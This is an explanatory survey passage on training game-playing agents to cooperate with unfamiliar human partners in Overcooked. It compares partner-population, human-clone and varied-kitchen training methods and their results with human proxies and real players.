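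*Do nothing* made up 58% of all actions in the recordings, according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024). The paper suggests that the game ran too fast for people to react at every step. Clones trained on these data stood in one place most of the time. An agent can score higher with such a partner by doing most of the work itself, but this habit works badly with a person who wants to help.

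### Tests of unusual situations

The 2019 agents are now mainly of historical interest. Before 2023, the best published scores in Counter Circuit with the same proxies were about 55, and Yu and colleagues' best agents scored about 110. Researchers have also learned more about what an agent's score with a clone doesn't measure.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific difficult inputs. They built situations in which the right response was obvious. For example, the agent should deliver a finished soup that someone left on a counter, and it should take over its partner's tasks if the partner stops moving.

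No agent trained with human models in four new kitchens passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-designed planner passed 86% of the tests with unusual states and 95% of those with unusual partners, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. Starting training games from positions in human recordings helped agents trained with clones pass more tests but did not raise their average score with held-out human models.

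Training with 20 clones instead of one raised both the test results and the average score. The clones differed only in their random seeds, so some of what an agent learns from a single clone may depend on that clone's own errors. Adding more clones cannot fill gaps in the recorded games, because every clone learns from the same ones.

### Clones as stand-ins for people

Yu and colleagues compared the 2019 clones with the people they were meant to imitate by measuring what share of the onions and deliveries each player handled in each game. The clones covered only part of the human range, so a test with them misses some of the ways people divide the work.

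They then tested four agents in Counter Circuit, pairing each with the proxy and with people. Each agent had trained with a population of other agents, and each population was built differently. Twelve volunteers played 24 games each in this kitchen. The scores in the table are averages over the two starting positions.

| Agent's training method | Score with proxy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
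| Trajectory diversity | 57 | 109 |
| Fictitious co-play | 94 | 123 |
| Maximum entropy population | 110 | 136 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 107 | 157 |

The researchers slowed the agents down when they played with people, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Trajectory diversity ranked last and fictitious co-play third, both with the proxy and with people. The top two agents scored nearly the same with the proxy, but people earned about one more soup per game with one of them, hidden-utility self-play, than with the other. Its training partners included some with their own preferences.

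Evaluation with a proxy is even less reliable for an agent that trained with a clone. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 80 people played one-minute games with nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second kitchen added tomato soup, so the players also had to agree on a recipe.

| Agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
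|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26 | 34 |
| Maximum entropy population | 76 | 64 |
| One human clone | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human games | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of population and human games | 91 | 93 |

The generative models could imitate many styles of play, and the agent met a different style in each training game. The last of these models learned from the maximum entropy population and was then adjusted to human games. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with this model did no better with a held-out human proxy than the agent trained with one clone, but with people it scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54. Liang and colleagues conclude that the clone-trained agent had learned to exploit the proxy. Holding back some of the recordings for the proxy did not prevent this, because a proxy made in the same way as the training clone can share its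 flaws.

Some players' comments fit this explanation. One wrote that the agent trained with the clone "did everything by himself" and ignored the onions the player had put on the counter for it. This behaviour would make sense with a partner that mostly stood still.

Human data were still useful, especially in the kitchen with two recipes. There, the clone-trained agent beat every agent trained directly with a population, and the best agent's lead over it was not statistically significant. It also beat the fictitious co-play agent in both kitchens, although Strouse and colleagues found the opposite in their tests with people. How well a clone works as a training partner therefore seems to depend on the kitchen, the recordings and the details of training.

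Clones also don't capture how people change over time. In a study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played repeated games with an agent gradually took over more of the deliveries, though the team's score stayed about the same. A clone with a fixed policy and no memory cannot change its role in this way, so an agent trained with it gets no practice responding to a partner who does.

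Researchers continue to use clones because they are cheap and can play any number of games. *ROTATE* (2025) uses clones of the 2019 players to estimate how well its agents would cooperate with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers on coordination with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. They trained their own human proxies on only three to five recorded games per kitchen, but they also recruited 73 people to play with their agents. The same training method ranked first with both the proxies and the people.

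## Overcooked: training with a population of partners

A clone can only imitate what people did in the recordings. Strouse and colleagues wanted to avoid using recordings when training an agent to work with people. Their method, fictitious co-play, replaces the clone with a varied set of partner agents trained without human data. They hoped that an agent that could work with all these partners could also work with people.

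### How fictitious co-play works

Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 agents by self-play, in separate runs that differed only in their random seeds. Each run lasted a billion steps, and every ten million steps they saved a copy of the agent, called a checkpoint. They kept three checkpoints from each run: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the one whose score was closest to half the finished agent's. This gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs.

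They then froze all 96 partners and trained a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game. The agent has to learn to adjust to these fixed partners, and its network has a memory that lets it do so during a game. For example, when two cooks meet head-on, some partners pass on the left and others on the right, and the agent can learn to watch which way its partner goes.

The researchers compared this with population play, in which 32 agents train together in random pairs. Such a population is less varied than its size suggests, because all its members play with the same mix of partners and earn the same reward for the same result. They therefore have the same best response and tend to converge on it. In the three-action game, separate self-play runs would leave about half the agents playing action 1 and half playing action 2, while agents trained together would probably all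 play the same action.

### Why weak partners matter

To find out what the checkpoints contributed, Strouse and colleagues trained agents without them. They also varied the partners' networks in width and in whether they had a memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game across the five original kitchens.

| Agent's training partners | With a human proxy | With new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
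|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints per seed | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Three checkpoints, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

An agent that has trained only with fully trained partners can rely on them to do their share. With an untrained partner, which contributes almost nothing, it delivered one soup per game, while the agent that had also trained with weak partners, taken from earlier checkpoints, delivered 8.6. Varying the partners' networks recovered some of the lost performance when training left out these checkpoints, but did not help when it included them.

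The number of seeds mattered less. With the human proxy, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with four seeds, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Twelve partners, from four seeds with three checkpoints each, prepared the agent much better than 32 finished agents did. Differences in skill among partners seem to have been more useful in these kitchens than additional conventions.

### The study with people

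Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a random sequence of agents. After every two games, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned ten cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, or a little over three soups per game.

Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play, with a model that imitated human play, or with fully trained partners only (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agent and about as well as the population-play agent.

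People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, though only narrowly to the clone-trained one (p = 0.047). They preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003) even though the two scored similarly, so people's preferences depend on more than the number of soups.

Two patterns in the game records may explain why the agent did well. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite pot 55.5% of the time, close to the 57% recorded for people, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

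The clone-trained agent might have narrowed the gap with a better clone. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen to split between the training clone and the proxy, a third less data than Carroll and colleagues had used.

### Maximum-entropy populations

Fictitious co-play leaves the variety of conventions to chance, and several seeds may settle on the same one. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, instead rewarded the partners for being different. Each partner still plays with a copy of itself, but its reward at each step becomes

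r − α log π̄(a | s),

where r is the game's reward, π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the partners give to action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Actions that are rare in the population therefore earn more. The average bonus, before scaling by α, is the entropy of π̄. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, split this entropy into two parts:

H(π̄) = (1/n) Σ H(πᵢ) + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

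The first part of the bonus measures how randomly each partner acts. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the partners differ from one another. If one partner always takes one action and the other always takes a different one, they earn a bonus of log 2, or about 0.69. Two identical partners that each choose between those actions with equal probability earn the same bonus, so the method can produce erratic partners as well as distinct ones. Zhao and colleagues saw some of both. Their partners followed less predictable routines, and one put an onion down in a random spot.

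The final agent also practises more with difficult partners. If it met all partners equally often, it could raise its average score by getting better with the easy ones and ignoring the rest. The method ranks the partners from easiest to hardest by the agent's current score with them, then draws each with a probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With five partners and β = 1, the agent plays with the hardest partner in 5 of every 15 games on average, and with the easiest in 1.

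In all five kitchens, an agent trained with five such partners and their checkpoints scored higher with a human proxy than a fictitious co-play agent trained from ten seeds. It also did better with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, scoring about as much on average as two people playing together. Strouse and colleagues used 32 seeds, so using only ten may have held fictitious co-play back a little. Researchers still combine the two ideas. For example, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains with 16 self-play partners, using a similar bonus to vary play style and intermediate checkpoints to vary skill.

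### A partner who prefers tomatoes

Every partner in these populations tries to earn points by delivering soup. The partners differ in skill and in the routes they take, but unlike many people, they have no preferences of their own. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that their method may produce poor partners for people who approach a task differently than its reward assumes.

Yu and colleagues built a kitchen called Distant Tomato to demonstrate the problem. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. All the partners trained for fictitious co-play learned to cook only onion soup, because it takes fewer steps, and so did the agent that trained with them. If a person who dislikes onions starts filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent adds an onion, which makes the soup worthless. Training partners from more random seeds would be unlikely to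 help, since onion soup is the best choice under the game's reward, and earlier checkpoints are just worse at making it.

Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives training partners rewards that differ from the game's:

R(s, a₁, a₂) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Each φ records whether an event has just happened, such as a player picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each weight w is drawn at random. A partner with a high weight for picking up tomatoes will keep fetching them even if this lowers the team's score. It trains alongside a co-learner that receives the ordinary reward.

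Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues count how often each event happens in a partner's games and keep a set of partners whose counts differ widely. These make up half of a pool of 36, and the rest are maximum-entropy partners. The final agent trains with the frozen pool to earn the game's normal reward, without access to its partner's reward function.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy that does not adapt, there is a hidden reward that makes it an equilibrium strategy. This result is weaker than it may seem, because a reward of zero for everything would satisfy it. A player who gains nothing from any action has no reason to change policy. The proof therefore does not show that random weights on a list of events will produce partners who behave like people.

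With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, the fictitious co-play agent scored 15.6 and the hidden-utility agent scored 277.9. Twelve people also played in the same kitchen.

| Agent's training method | Wrong ingredient added, per game | Tomato correctly added, per game | Score when people preferred onions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 0.37 | 0 | 344 |
| Maximum entropy population | 0.41 | 0 | 325 |
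| Hidden-utility self-play | 0.21 | 1.41 | 340 |

The first two columns count the agent's actions on pots that already held some tomatoes. Only the hidden-utility agent ever helped finish a tomato soup, though it still made mistakes. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as much as the fictitious co-play agent, so learning to follow other preferences did little to lower its score with them.

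The method depends on the designer's list of events. If the list leaves out where players put their plates, for instance, no partner will have a preference about it. Random preferences alone are also not enough. In Counter Circuit, the agent did worse with a human proxy when the pool contained no maximum-entropy partners.

### Sampling partners from a generative model

However a designer builds a population, it contains a limited number of partners, and a new person's style may fall between them. Liang and colleagues addressed this with a model that can generate new partners. The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises one player's style in 16 numbers, written z. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. The two networks train together to maximise

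E[ Σ log p(aₜ | z, history) ] − β KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where q(z | game) is the encoder's distribution over styles. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from this distribution is likely to give a plausible style. For each training game, the method draws a new z and lets the decoder play as the partner. A z that falls between two known styles can produce a partner that mixes their habits.

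The model can learn from human games, simulated games or both. Liang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 games between members of a simulated population. They could then adapt it to people by training it further on a small number of human games and drawing z from around the average human style.

Sampling from a model usually worked better than training with the population directly. When the agents played with people, it raised the fictitious co-play agent's score from 26 to 58 in Counter Circuit and from 34 to 65 in Multi-strategy Counter, the kitchen with two recipes. The maximum-entropy agent's score rose from 64 to 88 in Multi-strategy Counter, but its increase from 76 to 81 in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant.

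The model cannot make up for every gap in its data. One population, built by rewarding partners for failing with one another, never learned to use tomatoes in the kitchen with two recipes. An agent trained with a model of that population did not learn to use them either and scored only 35.

### When human data help

Strouse and colleagues concluded that an agent could cooperate well with people without any human data. Liang and colleagues found that human data mattered more in Multi-strategy Counter, a more complex kitchen than Counter Circuit. In Multi-strategy Counter, their clone-trained agent beat every agent trained directly with a simulated population. In Counter Circuit, it did not beat all of them. A possible explanation is that simulated partners all favour the most efficient recipe, while even a few recordings show that people also cook the other one.

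But Liang and colleagues also trained an agent without human data, by pairing it with a model of the maximum-entropy population. It scored 88 in Multi-strategy Counter, about the same as the clone-trained agent's 85. Adapting the model to human games raised the agent's score by 5 points there, which could be chance, and by 10 points in Counter Circuit. In the complex kitchen, human data therefore gave an advantage over plain populations but added little to a generative model of a good population.

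The two studies also got different results on whether fictitious co-play beats training with a clone. Liang and colleagues used eight seeds instead of 32, but this is unlikely to fully explain the difference. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with a proxy, using eight seeds lowered deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1. In Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues' fictitious co-play agent scored less than half as much as their clone-trained agent. Training time may have contributed. Liang and colleagues trained agents for 100 million steps with simulated partners and 150 million with human data, while Strouse and colleagues trained theirs for a billion.

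### Collapsed variety and worst partners

Teiletche and colleagues examined how varied self-play populations are, starting with a game in which two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five populations of four agents. On average, the agents in a population chose 2.8 different landmarks between them, and in one population all four chose the same one.

The average is about what we would expect by chance, since four independent random choices would cover 2.7 landmarks. More seeds would solve this problem. If each of 32 seeds chose at random, only about one population in 2,500 would miss a landmark.

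Extra seeds would probably help less in this Overcooked kitchen, where all 20 self-play agents almost never delivered soup. Players there earn rewards for completing each part of the job, and fetching onions and putting them in pots made up 80% of the agents' recorded actions. Delivering soup made up roughly 0% for every agent. An agent that trains with such partners seldom needs to carry onions itself, so it is of little use to a partner that only serves soup.

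Teiletche and colleagues propose using a language model to write the partners. Their method, PopGen, prompts the model to write many descriptions of how someone might play, such as specialising in moving onions to the pot, and then to select the best. The model turns each description into a short program that can play the game. Another model checks whether the program's play matches the description, and a third suggests corrections.

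In testing, the resulting agents played with four scripted partners, each limited to certain tasks, such as filling pots or serving soup. The worst score in the table is the agent's score with the partner it did worst with, averaged over five training runs.

| Agent's training partners | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Finished self-play agents | 63 | 0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 41 | 0 |
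| Maximum entropy population | 34 | 2 |
| Partners rewarded for failing with one another | 86 | 11 |
| PopGen | 121 | 31 |

PopGen's advantage is less secure than it looks from the averages. The standard deviation of its worst score across runs was 45, so at least one run must have scored far below 31. PopGen averaged 341 with one of the scripted partners but between 36 and 53 with the other three.

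The fictitious co-play population was also a weak version of the method. It had only four seeds, its partners had not learned to deliver soup, and the final agent trained for 4 million steps. The choice of test partners may also have given PopGen an advantage, because they were programs with narrow roles, much like its own partners. The language model had not seen the test partners, however. Teiletche and colleagues did not test any of the agents with people.

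A further experiment gives better evidence that distinct behaviours matter. The researchers kept the pool at eight partners but varied the number of different programs in it from one to eight, using copies to fill the pool. With one or two programs, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score rose, averaging up to 39.

In Overcooked, the programs behaved as described in 63% of test games, compared with 41% for partners that learned from rewards a language model wrote for the same descriptions. A partner trained with a hidden reward for tomatoes may likewise earn it in a way that looks nothing like how a person who likes tomatoes would behave.

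### Measuring variety

In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built a population for Overcooked with more varied behaviour than those made by other methods, but an agent trained with it was worse at cooperating with new partners. They tried several measures of variety, and none was a good guide to how well the agent would do. They think a population is more useful if it helps the agent learn to work out what its partner is doing.

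Zhang and colleagues measured how varied each population was by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its partners' actions. Across the five original kitchens, the divergence averaged 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for the maximum-entropy population and 0.30 for their own population. Theirs was the least varied by this measure, but it produced the agent that scored highest with people. Its partners had trained in many different kitchens, which may have mattered more than how much they differed from one another.

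An average can also hide near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar maximum-entropy partners were practically the same, with a divergence of only 0.005. A high divergence may also reflect differences that do not matter to a teammate. Two cooks who carry only onions but walk different routes count as different, so a population can score well on this measure even if none of its members cooks tomato soup.

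## Overcooked: training with one partner in many kitchens

Most of the agents in the last two sections trained and were tested in the same kitchen, and only their partners varied. But an unfamiliar partner can also make an agent fail by leading it into a situation it has never seen, such as a kitchen with plates on several counters. If this is the main reason agents fail with new partners, training in varied situations could replace training with varied partners, and an agent could keep training with a copy of itself.

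### Unfamiliar states and clashing conventions

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliar states explain most of the failures with strangers in Overcooked. They use a variant of the cat and dog game to show how this problem differs from a clash of conventions. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* if the animal is a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 if it is a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses. An even-numbered bulb always means cat, so Bob can guess correctly without a convention about which button Alice presses.

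Ten pairs that trained by self-play failed when they swapped partners. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had learned to read only some of the bulbs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner. Varying the partner solved the problem only because it showed Bob more bulbs.

### Starting games from other pairs' positions

To test this explanation, the researchers trained two groups of ten agents in each of the five original kitchens, one by ordinary self-play and the other by self-play with different starting positions. In each of ten rounds, every pair from the second group played some games, and the researchers saved every tenth state. Each of these agents then trained with a copy of itself, starting every game from a randomly chosen saved state. The agents therefore practised in situations that arise between unfamiliar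 partners, but they never trained with one another.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training, self-play | Ordinary training, cross-play | New starting positions, self-play | New starting positions, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
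| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents from separate runs already cooperated almost perfectly, but they might still fail to cooperate with people. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019, the agents could stop making progress even in Cramped Room once a person had put plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

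The new starting positions closed almost all of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states and is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination. The remaining gaps are about two soups per game in Counter Circuit and three and a half in Coordination Ring. Players in both kitchens have to get past each other around a central counter, so disagreement about which way to go could explain part of these gaps.

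The saved positions also came from games with the same partners that each agent later met in the test, so these positions may have prepared the agent for those partners' habits in particular. Forkel and colleagues found that strong entropy regularisation also brings self-play and cross-play scores together in these kitchens, but that result fits both explanations, because acting more randomly takes agents into more states and also steers separate runs towards the same policy.

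### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where experiencing more states should not be enough. Each player sees only two cells in every direction. The program picks one of two recipes, and only one player can see which. The right soup earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20, so a player who ignores the other and alternates between the two soups earns nothing on average.

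In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, the informed player can take a penalty to press a button that shows the recipe to the other player for a while. The "test-time protocol" kitchens have no such button, but the players find out whether each delivery was correct, so strangers could work out a code as they play. In the "demo cook" kitchens, the informed player can only demonstrate the recipe, such as by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

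Self-play agents learned private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With new partners they often stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. The table gives cross-play scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind, with self-play scores in brackets.

| Training method | Grounded coordination | Test-time protocol | Demo cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 (154) | −81 (145) | 36 (172) |
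| New starting positions | −17 (156) | −55 (161) | 112 (170) |
| Other-Play | 4 (122) | −3 (121) | 47 (149) |
| Fictitious co-play | 46 (64) | 6 (35) | 1 (22) |

The new starting positions raised cross-play scores in the first two kitchens but left them below zero, so a pair would have scored higher by delivering nothing. They helped much more in the demo cook kitchen, where they beat Other-Play. An agent can tell the recipe from an ingredient being carried to the pot, without any code, so one that can handle unfamiliar states may be able to infer it. In a larger demo cook kitchen, however, the two methods scored about the same, 60 and 62.

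Agents trained with fictitious co-play never averaged below zero, but they delivered few soups even when paired with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues used only eight seeds and suggest that a larger population might help. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still uses one of these kitchens, the simpler demo cook kitchen, to test whether agents can communicate through what they pay attention to.

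### Self-play in generated kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the whole kitchen instead of the starting position. Their method, cross-environment cooperation, is plain self-play that maximises

J(π) = E[ S(π, π, m) ], with the kitchen m drawn at random,

where S(π, π, m) is the score of policy π with a copy of itself in kitchen m. Fictitious co-play does the reverse, keeping the kitchen fixed and drawing the partner at random.

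The kitchen generator takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens and places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving area where a player can reach them. It then adds more objects, places the players and rotates about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agents trained for 3 billion steps, so even with a new kitchen at every step, each agent would have trained in fewer than one in 30 million of them.

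*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a benchmark for cooperation with new partners in new kitchens. Jha and colleagues note that agents did poorly on it with new partners, and that its kitchen generator could produce layouts where the task was impossible.

An agent that trains in a single kitchen can learn a fixed sequence, such as going to the third cell from the left and interacting. No such sequence works in every kitchen, so an agent that trains in many has to learn what onions, pots and plates are for. In Counter Circuit, one agent trained by ordinary self-play learned to go round clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together. An agent trained in many kitchens could work with either.

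Jha and colleagues also tried the method in a small grid game. Two players start on opposite sides and earn a reward while they occupy different goal squares, so each has to go to the goal the other leaves free. An agent trained on random layouts scored 0.93 with new partners on a layout it had not seen in training, close to the 0.955 that a perfect responder would score. Agents whose networks had no memory could not learn the game, which suggests that the agent has to adjust to its partner during play.

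When the researchers added a second pair of goals, so that four arrangements earned the reward instead of two, the score with new partners fell to 0.40. This was still higher than the scores for fictitious co-play (0.25) and ordinary self-play (0.08). The score may have fallen because the larger game is harder to learn, but we would also expect a drop if separate runs had more conventions to choose from.

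The researchers kept the five original Overcooked kitchens out of the cross-environment agents' training set, then used them to test cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs are paired. The cross-environment agents averaged 130.5, more than agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play in the test kitchen itself. In 100 new generated kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero. When the cross-environment agents trained for another 100 million steps by self-play in one original kitchen, their cross-play score rose there but fell in the new kitchens.

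High cross-play scores could also mean that all runs happened to learn the same routine. Jha and colleagues therefore paired agents trained with different methods, and the cross-environment agents did about as well with these partners as the population-trained agents.

### Scores and ratings from 80 people

Eighty people recruited through Prolific then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent scored higher than the self-play agent and the fictitious co-play agent (p < 0.001 against fictitious co-play), although it had never trained in either kitchen. It scored lower than an agent trained with E3T, a method that uses self-play in one kitchen but makes the partner act at random some of the time and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions.

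After each game, people rated the agent on seven qualities. They rated the cross-environment agent as the most consistent and enjoyable partner, the best at adapting to them, and the least frustrating. The version with extra training in the test kitchen also received significantly better ratings than the E3T agent (p < 0.01), although it scored lower.

The cross-environment agent collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues noticed that it tended to get out of a person's way even when this lost the team points, and that adapting to someone who plays badly can also lower the score. Getting out of the way is useful in almost any kitchen, whatever route the partner takes, so an agent can learn it from many kitchens without training with many partners.

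### Adding a frozen partner population

Jha and colleagues also varied the partner and the kitchen together by training in generated kitchens with an E3T partner that acted at random half the time. The average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They think the noisy partner slowed learning and that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues later had more success with cross-environment co-play. They first train several agents separately by self-play in generated kitchens, and keep early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, drawing both a partner and a kitchen at random. The new agent maximises

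E[ S(π, π′, m) ] − λL, with the partner π′ and kitchen m drawn at random,

where L is the average of −log p(next state | game so far, own action) and λ sets its weight. L is small when the agent predicts the next state of the kitchen well. The partner's action affects that state, so the agent has to learn to anticipate what its partner will do.

*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) had already presented a method that combines varied partners with varied environments in Overcooked, although Zhang and colleagues write that no one had successfully done this before. The method makes partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random behaviour, and favours those that the agent is just learning to work with.

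Zhang and colleagues first tested their method in a foraging game, where two players earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with fixed goals, by self-play or fictitious co-play, failed when the goals moved. The cross-environment agent, trained on many maps, handled the moved goals with a familiar partner but did worse with a new one. When the partner and the goal positions were both new, it earned about half as much as the fictitious co-play agent. The players must choose the same goal, and agents from separate cross-environment training runs did not learn compatible ways of choosing it.

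Agents from different training runs also preferred different actions in Overcooked. In one Counter Circuit position, an agent holds an onion just below the right-hand pot and faces left. Agents from some runs preferred to move left there, and others preferred to move up or use the pot. In the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some moved up, to go round clockwise, and others moved right, to go anticlockwise. All these agents had trained in generated kitchens, so training in varied kitchens had not led them all to choose the same direction.

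These differences don't necessarily cause failures, because one player may give way. But the co-play agent, which had practised with both kinds of partner, scored higher in cross-play than the cross-environment agent, both in the original kitchens and in 100 new ones.

Each of 73 people also played six games in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, one with each of six agents. The co-play agent earned a significantly higher average score than any of the others, including the cross-environment agent. Participants also rated the co-play agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

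The agent's actions show some of this adaptation. In one Coordination Ring position, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. The agent tends to put its onion in the nearer pot when its partner is well trained, leaving the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to go to the upper pot and complete a soup by itself.

The prediction task may also have contributed to the improvement, since cross-play scores fell clearly when the researchers removed it. The co-play agent and its six partners each practised for 3 billion steps, so training them all took about seven times as many steps as training a single cross-environment agent. Because all its partners trained for the game's ordinary reward, the co-play agent never practised with partners who have their own preferences, such as a cook who prefers tomatoes.

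### Varied partners from one kitchen

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners without generating any kitchens. They penalise a partner for coming close to a chosen state, so that it has to find another way to do the task. The partner's reward at each step becomes

r − α Σ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε), summed over the blocked states s̃,

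where r is the game's reward, s′ is the state the players have just reached, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In most kitchens, the researchers block one state at a time. The final agent trains for the ordinary reward, half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with one of these partners. It does not know which state its partner is avoiding.

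Some states are essential to the task. For example, a partner that avoids picking up plates cannot deliver soup. The method therefore estimates how much blocking a state lowers the expected return, and gradually makes the most harmful blocks less likely. Hidden-utility self-play also changes the partner's reward, but it requires the designer to supply a list of events, while state blocking draws its states from earlier training games.

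One test of the method was a game in which four players start in the middle of a grid and must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to divide the goals among the players. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 in cross-play. Agents trained with fictitious co-play scored 236 in cross-play, and agents trained with state blocking scored 957.

The table gives cross-play scores in Overcooked, leaving out Asymmetric Advantages, where most methods did well.

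| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State blocking scored highest in every kitchen with 30 million training steps, a hundredth of what cross-environment cooperation used. In Counter Circuit, its score fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies of the agent itself, so it needed both. The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because Kang and colleagues used each kitchen's test results to choose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked states for that kitchen.

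Fictitious co-play beat cross-environment cooperation in three of these four kitchens, whereas Jha and colleagues had found the opposite on average. One team trained its fictitious co-play agents for 30 million steps and the other for 3 billion, so the ranking may depend on such training details. It is therefore unclear whether training in many kitchens prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners better than training with a good population of partners does when the kitchen is known in advance.

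Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play with seven agents in all five original kitchens. The state-blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per delivery and got the best coordination ratings. But each agent had trained for only one kitchen. The single-kitchen agents that Jha and colleagues tested scored nothing in new kitchens, so a developer would probably have to train a new state-blocking agent for every kitchen.

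## Partner populations built to disagree with one another

State blocking pushes a partner into an unusual routine, but the new routine may still be compatible with the old one. Another group of methods checks for this during training by rewarding each new partner for doing well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already found, because two policies that cannot work together probably follow different conventions.

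### Rewarding a low cross-play score

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, call their version of this idea LIPO. It trains the whole population at once, which can make training unstable, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025). Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead add partners one at a time and freeze the earlier ones. They call their method CoMeDi. Without its later additions, each new policy π maximises

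J(π, π) − α J(π, π*),

where π* is the earlier partner that π does best with, and α sets the weight of the cross-play score.

Suppose a first run of the three-action game has settled on action 1, and α is 0.5.

| New policy | Self-play score | Cross-play score with action 1 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays action 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Always plays action 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
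| Always plays action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

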